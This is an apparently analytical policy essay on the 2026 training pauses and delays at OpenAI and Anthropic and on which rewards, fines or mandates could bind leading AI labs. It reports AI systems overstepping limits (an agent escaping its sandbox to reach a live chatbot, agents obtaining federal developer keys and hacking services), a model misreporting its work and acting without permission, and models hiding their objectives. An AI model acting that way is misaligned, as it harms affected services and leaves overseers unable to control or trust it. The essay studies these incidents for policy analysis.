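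On 20 September, an OpenAI agent meant to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to halt development came on 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for only about a week.

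Condon also reports that a few hours before that decision, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's report gives only the escape of 20 September as the reason for the pause, but the timing suggests that public embarrassment may have contributed.

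The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was also less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Instead of releasing it, OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

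The cancellation may have been expensive. If OpenAI's $12.5 billion shortfall in annualized revenue grew steadily over two months, the company earned about $1 billion less than it had planned. The lack of an October release can explain only part of this, because the poor reception of GPT-6.2 also hurt sales. OpenAI could also have lost customers by releasing a dishonest model.

Anthropic's delay is different because the company says no incident or suspected incident caused it. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work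 that advances the frontier, many of them to alignment. Reassigning them may set Anthropic back more than the delay itself, since a lab can use idle chips for other work but can't easily hire another 100 experts.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic changed its plans. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who would be well placed to check.

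### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It published the estimate with Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its response to Amodei's essay. The effect is small because the delay affects one stage of training at one company, while Anthropic's smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue.

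Anthropic made a second promise that could matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waits like this in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new frontier model. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

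All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also leave out other benefits of waiting. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a thief from copying its next model, the delay is useful even if the frontier advances just as fast.

The delay is short, though, by Amodei's own standard. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. Three days is less than 1% of a year. Lifland thinks even a year or two would fall well short, and that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day wait is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

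### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic announced the delay about five weeks after it published its prospectus. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow its progress only if the rest of the industry did too. This is his paraphrase, but it closely matches Amodei's September essay, in which Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did and wrote that common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry.

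The delay doesn't flatly contradict that position, because Anthropic is trying to meet its own standard for one model and has not accepted a general limit on how fast it improves its models. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". But six weeks is a longer delay than a reader of Mowshowitz's summary would have expected Anthropic to accept alone.

A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it is a poor guide to how much a company values restraint. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also understood Anthropic to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve AI. But Anthropic also gave investors a reason to expect delays. Nolan reports that it warned them that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for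 example by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure alignment.

Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. Amodei writes only that the company decided "recently", so the decision may have come before or after the sale. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News gives no cause, so the rise isn't evidence that investors reward restraint.

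### Why a firm with a lot at stake might act alone

Olson's theory allows for a large firm to show restraint without a selective incentive. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared good to pay the whole cost itself. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and is worth $5 billion to all AI developers together, a company with 40% of the industry's business gains $2 billion and would pay for the measure on its own. A company with 1% gains only $50 million, so it leaves the cost to others. Olson described this result as a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

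Even a privileged group gets too little of the collective good. The company with a 40% share receives 40 cents of every dollar of benefit, so it won't fund measures that bring the industry less than $2.50 for each dollar spent. The smaller firms add nothing, because they already benefit from what the large one has done.

A leading lab has a lot to lose, which can justify a lot of caution. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November. If a month's delay costs $1 billion, as in the earlier example, it pays for itself when it lowers the chance of an accident that would destroy the company by 0.08 percentage points. A lab worth $200 million would pay at most $160,000 for the same reduction in risk. By this reasoning, a leader might restrain itself because it is large, which is the opposite of what the selective-incentives argument suggests.

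The 2026 decisions partly fit Olson's theory. Two leaders slowed down without payment, and they stopped for far less time than they think the world needs. But much of the benefit went to the companies that acted. OpenAI's two pauses made its systems harder to escape from, and the cancellation kept an unreliable product from its customers. A company would do these things even if it didn't care about its industry. Anthropic's delay is a better example of a firm supplying a shared good, although protecting its models from theft also benefits Anthropic directly.

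The theory fits some other evidence less well. Google has more cash and chips of its own than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it made none of these four decisions. That might be because Google earns most of its money outside AI, so it has less at stake in public trust in AI relative to its wealth. Smaller developers also sometimes show restraint themselves. China's Z.ai, for example, briefly withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons.

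Restraint also differs from most shared goods because rivals can undo it. A lighthouse that one shipping company pays for keeps working whatever other ships do, but when one lab delays a dangerous model, another may release a similar one a few weeks later. A leader's stake therefore justifies a delay only if the delay prevents an accident that its rivals wouldn't cause anyway. This gives a leading lab more reason to fix problems in its own systems than to slow the frontier, and most of OpenAI's restraint consisted of such fixes.

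### Why the largest firm is hard to punish

Olson's privileged group explains who might act without an agreement. If the labs did agree to slow down, a large firm might be the first to break the agreement. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, who usually threaten a price war to prevent this. Olivier Compte, Frédéric Jenny and Patrick Rey, in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (2002), show that this threat may not deter the largest member, because its rivals may not have enough capacity to take its customers.

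Suppose customers want 100 units and each unit earns $1 of profit at the agreed price. A large firm can make 80 units, and its small rivals can make 30 between them. If they divide sales in proportion to capacity, the large firm sells about 73 units. By undercutting slightly, it can sell 80 and gain about $7. The rivals then start a price war, but they can supply only 30 units. Customers still have to buy the other 70 from the large firm, which earns $70 by charging the old price. It therefore loses about $3 in each later period, which would deter only a patient firm. If the rivals could make 100 units, they could reduce its profit to nothing.

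If AI labs agreed to pause training, they would deter cheating by threatening to resume if any member did. Resuming would hurt the cheat only if the others could catch up with it or take its customers. Mistral and Cohere could do neither to OpenAI, so a pact that relied on small labs to stop a leader from cheating would be weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a greater threat to one another because they are close in capability and computing power.

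Even the leaders may lack spare capacity. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had used up so much of its compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that short of compute couldn't take many customers from a rival that breaks a pause.

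The threat would also weaken if one lab pulled far ahead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. If that acceleration gave one developer a lead the others couldn't close, they would have little left to threaten it with. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce now, while the leading labs are close together.

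None of the 2026 decisions tests this theory, because each company acted alone. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. By December, OpenAI was proposing common thresholds that no developer should pass without showing that its safeguards work, and it argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to release less can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

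### Did either company have something to win or lose?

Neither company gave compute, insurance, a government contract or legal protection as a reason for slowing down. Companies don't always disclose their motives, so the other pressures on them also matter.

**Accidents** are the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's two pauses. Both began after its safeguards failed, and OpenAI tied the restart of training to better ones. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic's Amodei gave OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for his September call to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. Nuclear operators similarly treated Three Mile Island as a warning to their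 whole industry.

**Customers** probably mattered most in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that lets an agent work unsupervised needs to know what the agent did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold a model that was less honest about its work. Customers would have much less reason to reward Anthropic for postponing a model they have never used.

**Lawsuits.** OpenAI's account of its first pause doesn't mention legal liability, but the company had good reason not to discuss it in public, since its models had just hacked five services. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who heads a leading lab, arguing that regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm and that following the rules should not protect them from lawsuits. Such protection is one of the main rewards that reformers have proposed.

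**Governments.** Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so the companies had little reason to fear a federal crackdown. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra one day before it signed the White House accord on safety controls. It may have wanted to have a good record when it signed, but the accord did not require it to cancel a model. Anthropic had a different political motive, because its voluntary steps also support its campaign for stricter laws.

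A chip shortage can make a pause in training cheaper. If OpenAI had more paying customers than it could serve, it could use some of the processors freed by the pause to serve them and recover part of the cost. Siddiqui reports the shortage and the talk of slowing down together, but there is no evidence that one caused the other.

**Staff goodwill** is the closest thing to a selective incentive in any of these episodes. Frontier researchers are scarce and can choose a careful employer over a careless one. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to stop alone, and acknowledged the intense competitive pressure against doing so. OpenAI had also lost employees and faced widely shared warnings from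 former researchers before Altman raised the idea of a joint pause.

Amodei says that recruitment already rewards responsible practices. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Amodei also has an obvious interest in describing Anthropic as the company talented people choose.

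Money is an imperfect substitute for this reward, because even a rich lab that can outbid others for many researchers can't hire those who refuse to work somewhere they consider reckless. The reward may also be worth more to a larger lab, since each researcher it loses was working on a more valuable business. No one has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic slowed down to keep or attract staff, and no published standard defines what a lab must do to earn the reward. It depends on what researchers believe about their employers, so a pause that changed very little could satisfy them.

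## Which rewards or duties could bind the leaders?

A capped reward can't compensate a frontier leader for waiting, because the losses from waiting grow with the firm and the reward doesn't. Three questions help identify measures that might work better: whether the reward or penalty grows with the firm, whether a leader can get a substitute elsewhere, and whether the measure requires restraint or only tests and paperwork.

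### Protection from lawsuits

Ball's 2025 proposal would protect certified developers from lawsuits when other people misuse their models. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, took a similar approach. Its first draft had the state's attorney general approve private certifying bodies and gave developers certified by those bodies a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

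Immunity is worth more to a lab with more users, and no company sells a substitute. If a leader estimated a 5% chance each year of a $20 billion judgment that immunity would prevent, the protection would be worth $1 billion a year. That is about what a month's delay would cost the hypothetical leader if a fifth of its revenue were at risk. Ball's version of immunity covers only misuse by others, so it would not have protected Anthropic from its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

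Whether a lab would have to show restraint depends on the certifier. Private certifiers compete for developers' business, and one way to attract a leading lab is to require very little. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which backed SB 813, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competition can work if certifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes.

A more basic objection is that the damages a lab expects to pay also give it a reason to be careful. A government that grants immunity worth $1 billion a year removes $1 billion a year of deterrence. The public gains only if the certifier's requirements prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits did.

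The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would instead protect verifiers. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), it would give licensed verifiers broad immunity for harms connected with their assessments, though people could still sue over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade more verifiers to enter the market, but it would make them less accountable than Freedman wants.

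### Permission to pause together

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains why a joint pause is especially hard to defend under American competition law. In such a pause, labs would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop developing such models until they had adequate safeguards. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an illegal restriction on output.

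Legal uncertainty alone may deter the labs from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests they may have set this limit because they feared regulators. An existing law treats joint research projects more leniently but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow, time-limited exception for specific dangers. Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement.

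Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a broader exemption in July 2026. Their amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would let companies coordinate delays to the training, use or release of AI if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. The notice would have to name the danger and the scope of the delay, and it would stay secret. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that looked anticompetitive. The Senate left the amendment available for a later vote, along with more than 100 others in that day's record, so its publication is weak evidence that it will pass.

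Only a government can grant this permission, and it is worth most to the companies that fear one another most. It makes delay cheaper. If the hypothetical leader waits alone for 30 days with a fifth of its revenue at risk, it loses about $1 billion. If its closest rivals wait too, its customers have few better models to switch to. If that reduced the share of revenue at risk to 0.5%, the month would cost about $25 million, and the $50 million reward in the worked example would be enough.

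The main objection is that labs could use safety as an excuse for a cartel. The amendment's information-sharing exemption explicitly excludes price-fixing and market-sharing, but the amendment doesn't repeat that wording for coordinated delays. It also permits labs to pause together without requiring any of them to do so, so a leader that stayed out could take customers from those that stopped.

### Tax credits for labs and for their customers

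In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for a tax credit on safety research, designed with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal. Arbel argues that the credit could influence the leading labs even though they already have plenty of money, and cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies were rich too, but the credit made this neglected research cheaper compared with their other projects, and hundreds of drugs followed. Arbel thinks safety research is similarly neglected. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%.

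This is a good reply to the claim that subsidies can't influence rich firms. A 25% credit takes 25 cents off every extra dollar of safety research, whether the lab has $10 million or $130 billion. But the drug example is weaker than it looks, because the 1983 law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales. And the credit does little for labs without taxable profits, which include many startups, unless the government pays it in cash.

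Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the credit is that safety research is hard to tell from work that simply makes models more capable. He replies that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make no sense to disguise that work for a modest subsidy. But a lab wouldn't need to disguise much to claim the credit for research it was going to do anyway. The credit also wouldn't require any lab to delay a model.

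Arbel's other tax proposal could be much more powerful. Customers would get a credit, for example 10%, when they paid for AI services that had passed a strict safety certification, so the benefit would grow with the lab's sales. If all the invented leader's sales qualified and it raised its prices enough to keep the whole credit, it would gain $6 billion a year, more than the $4.9 billion a 30-day delay costs if it earns nothing in that time. Even half the credit would cover the more realistic estimate of $1 billion. An uncertified leader could match the price advantage only by giving its customers a similar discount at its own expense.

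The government could make a delay a condition of certification, though Arbel doesn't propose this. The obstacle is the cost to taxpayers. A 10% credit on all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales would come to about $13 billion a year at their autumn run rates, and much of that would pay for precautions the labs might have taken anyway.

The credit could also reach foreign developers. American tax advantages for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products, and Arbel expects foreign labs to seek certification for the same reason. The credit would not affect people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

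### Faster permits for power and data centres

A government could approve power lines and data centres sooner for developers that meet a safety standard. President Biden did something similar in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres with security conditions attached. President Trump revoked the order that July and told agencies to speed up permits without those conditions.

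The reward is worth more to labs that plan to build more. If the hypothetical leader earns its $60 billion a year with 5 gigawatts of capacity, opening a 1-gigawatt site six months early could bring in about $6 billion, before operating costs. A leader could instead build in another country, install its own generators or rent capacity from a company that already has permits, but none of these is a quick or complete substitute.

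Permits are still a poor reward for restraint, because they help a lab add computing power faster. A lab that waited a month to get a large site six months early might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than if it hadn't waited. The reward is also hard to take back once the site is running. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, the permit would often go to the company they rent from, which would have to include the safety condition in the lease.

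### Safety conditions on chips and cloud capacity

The conditions on chip imports that Brundage lists would, on their own, mainly affect foreign labs. To reach the American leaders, Congress would have to bar chip makers and cloud companies from supplying the largest developers unless those developers met an outside standard. Under such a law, no cloud company would lose a customer to a less careful competitor, as could happen if suppliers enforced the standard voluntarily.

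Such a rule would affect even Google, which owns its data centres but relies on other companies to make its chips. Felstead notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, as the Dutch company ASML does on the machines that print the finest circuits. A lab could keep using the chips it had, but it would soon need more. OpenAI and Anthropic each expected to roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026, so without new chips either would have ended the year with about a quarter of what it planned.

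Governments would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands to control chip production, and chip sales are hard to police. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive in December about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Officials could also use control over chips for other ends, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning of how that might happen.

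### Insurance that a leader can't provide for itself

A leader can now avoid an insurer's conditions by paying for its own accidents. Trout's proposed mandate would remove that option by requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. Coverage from a company's own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive, would not count.

Trout compares this with a badly designed mandate that covers many companies and many small harms, with policies of around $100 million. Several insurers would compete for that business, and they would probably put little work into each customer, adjust prices only as claims arrived, and exclude disasters if the law let them. Google and Microsoft would meet the requirement through captive insurers, which they own. Smaller firms would have to satisfy an outside insurer, so this version would bind them more than the leaders, which is the pattern the mandate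 is meant to break.

Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. When several insurers compete, a company can accept one insurer's help in reducing its risks and then move to a cheaper one. A single insurer keeps more of the benefit of preventing accidents, so it has more reason to pay for inspections and safety research. A mutual's members also know the technology and can put pressure on one another. Nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. One exception is American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by investors. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases part of each plant's charge on an engineering score.

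Evidence from pollution insurance supports the focus on catastrophes. Insuring large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insuring small, frequent spills has at best made companies slightly more careful and has sometimes made them less careful.

Insurance premiums could be large enough to matter even to a leader. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse catastrophic AI risks or charge more than 10% of the amount covered. At 10%, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. If the mutual charged 50% more to a lab that released models without waiting for its inspectors, the surcharge would be $1 billion. Avoiding it would offset the hypothetical leader's estimated loss from a month's delay. The mutual could also refuse cover, which would stop the lab from operating legally. Few small labs could pay $2 billion, which is a good reason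 to limit the mandate to major developers.

Several things could weaken the scheme:

- **Too little money.** Five members paying $2 billion each would contribute $10 billion a year, so a single $20 billion claim would use up two years of premiums. The mutual would need help from other insurers, its members or the government.
- **Low standards.** Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A single insurer could therefore keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout recommends stricter liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it behaved as carefully as its rivals.
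- **Unforeseen dangers.** Trout finds that insurers price dangers they know about fairly well, even when the probabilities are uncertain, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures of the pandemic caught them out. Insurers also have more trouble preventing deliberate misuse than accidents.

The mandate would also clash with Ball's proposal, because a lab that nobody can sue has little liability to insure. No government has adopted Trout's plan.

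### Why the size of a fine matters

Fines apply whether or not a lab wants anything from the government, but a fixed fine has the same weakness as a fixed reward. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about six and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

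These laws also require fairly little restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state lawmakers turned from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar consensus emerging around safety frameworks that developers publish and carry out. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. A lab that promises to stop at a certain level of danger can therefore face a fine if it carries on, but the lab writes the promise itself and can later change it.

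Daily fines are larger, though still small for a leader. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Suppose that obeying an order costs a lab a fifth of its revenue while the order lasts. The $2 million fine would exceed that cost for any lab with less than about $3.7 billion in annual revenue. The hypothetical leader would lose $33 million a day by obeying, so even the $20 million fine would be cheaper. In reality, a company that openly defied the government would also face court orders and public anger, but the fine alone would bind only the smaller firm.

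The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover grows with the company. If a violation is certain to bring the maximum fine, and obeying puts a fifth of revenue at risk, the fine outweighs a delay of up to

0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15 years, or about 55 days.

The result is the same for a company with €1 billion in turnover as for one with €100 billion, because the lab's size cancels out. A 50% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh about 27 days. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could cost a leader far more than 3% of its turnover. European law is therefore the strongest of these duties already in force. Its main weaknesses are that it sets no fixed waiting period and lets the developer judge first whether its own risks are acceptable.

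### What the federal bills would add

In 2026, the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bipartisan bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since published a revised version without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

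By 4 December there were three major proposals, none of them law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The power to block matters more than the size of any fine, because a company loses whatever a blocked release would have earned and can't pay to get approval elsewhere.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least. It relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would also rely on independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

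The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources used for new models, and could require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three proposals that would directly limit how fast a leader improves its models, which a licence for public release does not do. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which might supply the stricter liability Trout's insurer needs.

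The draft would give the government emergency powers to halt development, and these would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, its spending would be eight times as high by the time those measures applied.

Exemptions could also leave a gap. An earlier federal draft, from June, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a rule would exempt small firms, but also a well-funded lab that sells nothing, however capable its models.

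### Why a voluntary scheme can't punish hard

A voluntary scheme needs penalties to stop its members from cheating, but harsh penalties can stop firms from joining. Let V be what membership is worth and M the cost of following the rules, which a cheat avoids. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and wrongly punish an honest member with probability w. The penalty is P. A member does better by being honest if

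(q − w)P > M,

and an honest firm gains from joining if

V − M > wP.

The small lab in the worked example gets a net reward of $30 million and pays about $13 million to comply. If inspectors catch half the cheats and wrongly punish 5% of honest members, the penalty must be above about $29 million to deter the lab from cheating, but below about $336 million for joining to be worth the risk.

When inspections are poor, there may be no penalty that both prevents cheating and is low enough for the lab to join. If inspectors catch 15% of cheats and wrongly punish 10% of honest members, the penalty would have to exceed $264 million to prevent cheating but stay below $168 million to attract the lab. Better inspections solve this problem, but a harsher penalty would only make the lab less willing to join.

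No penalty would bind the hypothetical leader, because it wouldn't join a voluntary scheme. A month's delay would cost it about $1 billion and joining would bring in only $50 million, so it would stay out even if inspectors never made a mistake. A compulsory scheme doesn't need to attract members, so it can set a high penalty as long as leaving the market would cost the firm more. It still has to avoid punishing honest reporting, because a lab that expects a heavy fine for every incident it discloses will look for reasons not to disclose them. Brundage therefore wants federal fines that also encourage companies to report their mistakes.

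### What rewards can do better than duties

Arbel's first argument for rewards is political. He wrote in April 2026 that there was little support in Washington for mandates, but that a senator could present a tax credit as an investment in American leadership. The bills introduced within months weaken this argument, although Congress has passed none of them. Rewards may still be easier to enact than mandates, and much easier to adjust, because a government can raise a subsidy as AI advances and cut it if progress stalls.

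Rewards can also help when nobody knows exactly what the rules should require. Arbel points out that AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a proven device that lawmakers could mandate. Funding for safety research and testing could help find one. Courts could later treat the practices that develop as the standard of reasonable care, so a voluntary scheme could become the basis for a binding one.

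Prestige may be the reward best suited to rich companies. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, and a public ranking of labs by the safety problems they solve. Leading labs can't buy peer recognition as easily as they buy compute, and their researchers may care more about recognition than a tax credit. Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme whose members earn a flag to fly at their site and have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify, so the programme may have caused only a small part of that difference.

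Arbel sees little downside in trying rewards, because they don't prevent stricter rules later. That is probably true of medals and research credits, but it is less true of immunity, which weakens the threat of lawsuits, and of fast permits, which help a lab build more powerful models sooner.

Brundage favours several independent sources of pressure, because a company that doesn't mind a higher insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit. Some combinations look especially useful. For example, if labs were allowed to pause together, each would lose less by delaying, and a duty backed by a turnover-based fine could keep a large firm from exploiting the others' restraint.

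| Proposal | Grows with the firm? | Can a leader get a substitute? | Requires restraint? | Status in December 2026 | Could it bind a leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Yes | Not a full one | Only if the certifier does | Proposal; SB 813 did not pass in 2025 | Possibly, but it weakens deterrence |
| Antitrust clearance | Yes | No | No, it only permits it | Senate amendment submitted in July | Not alone, but it makes delay cheaper |
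| Tax credit for research | Yes | Irrelevant, since it changes relative costs | No | Proposal | It could shift research, not releases |
| Tax credit for customers | Yes | Only at its own expense | Only if certification does | Proposal | Yes, at great public cost |
| Faster permits | Yes | Partly | Only if the government adds it | Fast permits exist without the safety conditions | Perhaps, but they speed up the race |
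| Chip and cloud conditions | Yes | Hardly, for new chips | Depends on the standard | Proposal for American leaders | Yes, if governments can enforce them |
| Trout's insurance mandate | Yes | No, captives don't count | Depends on the insurer | Proposal | Yes, if the mutual is strict and well funded |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only by leaving the market | Partly | In force | Yes, for delays of weeks |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Mostly transparency | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 | For paperwork, but hardly for delay |
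| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Yes, through the power to block models | No | Only if the government blocks a model | Not law | Yes, if the government uses the power |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through licensing | No | Before release | Introduced, not law | Yes, for releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through the power to block and limit models | No | Yes, including internal use and the pace of progress | Discussion draft | Yes, but most measures would start after 18 months |
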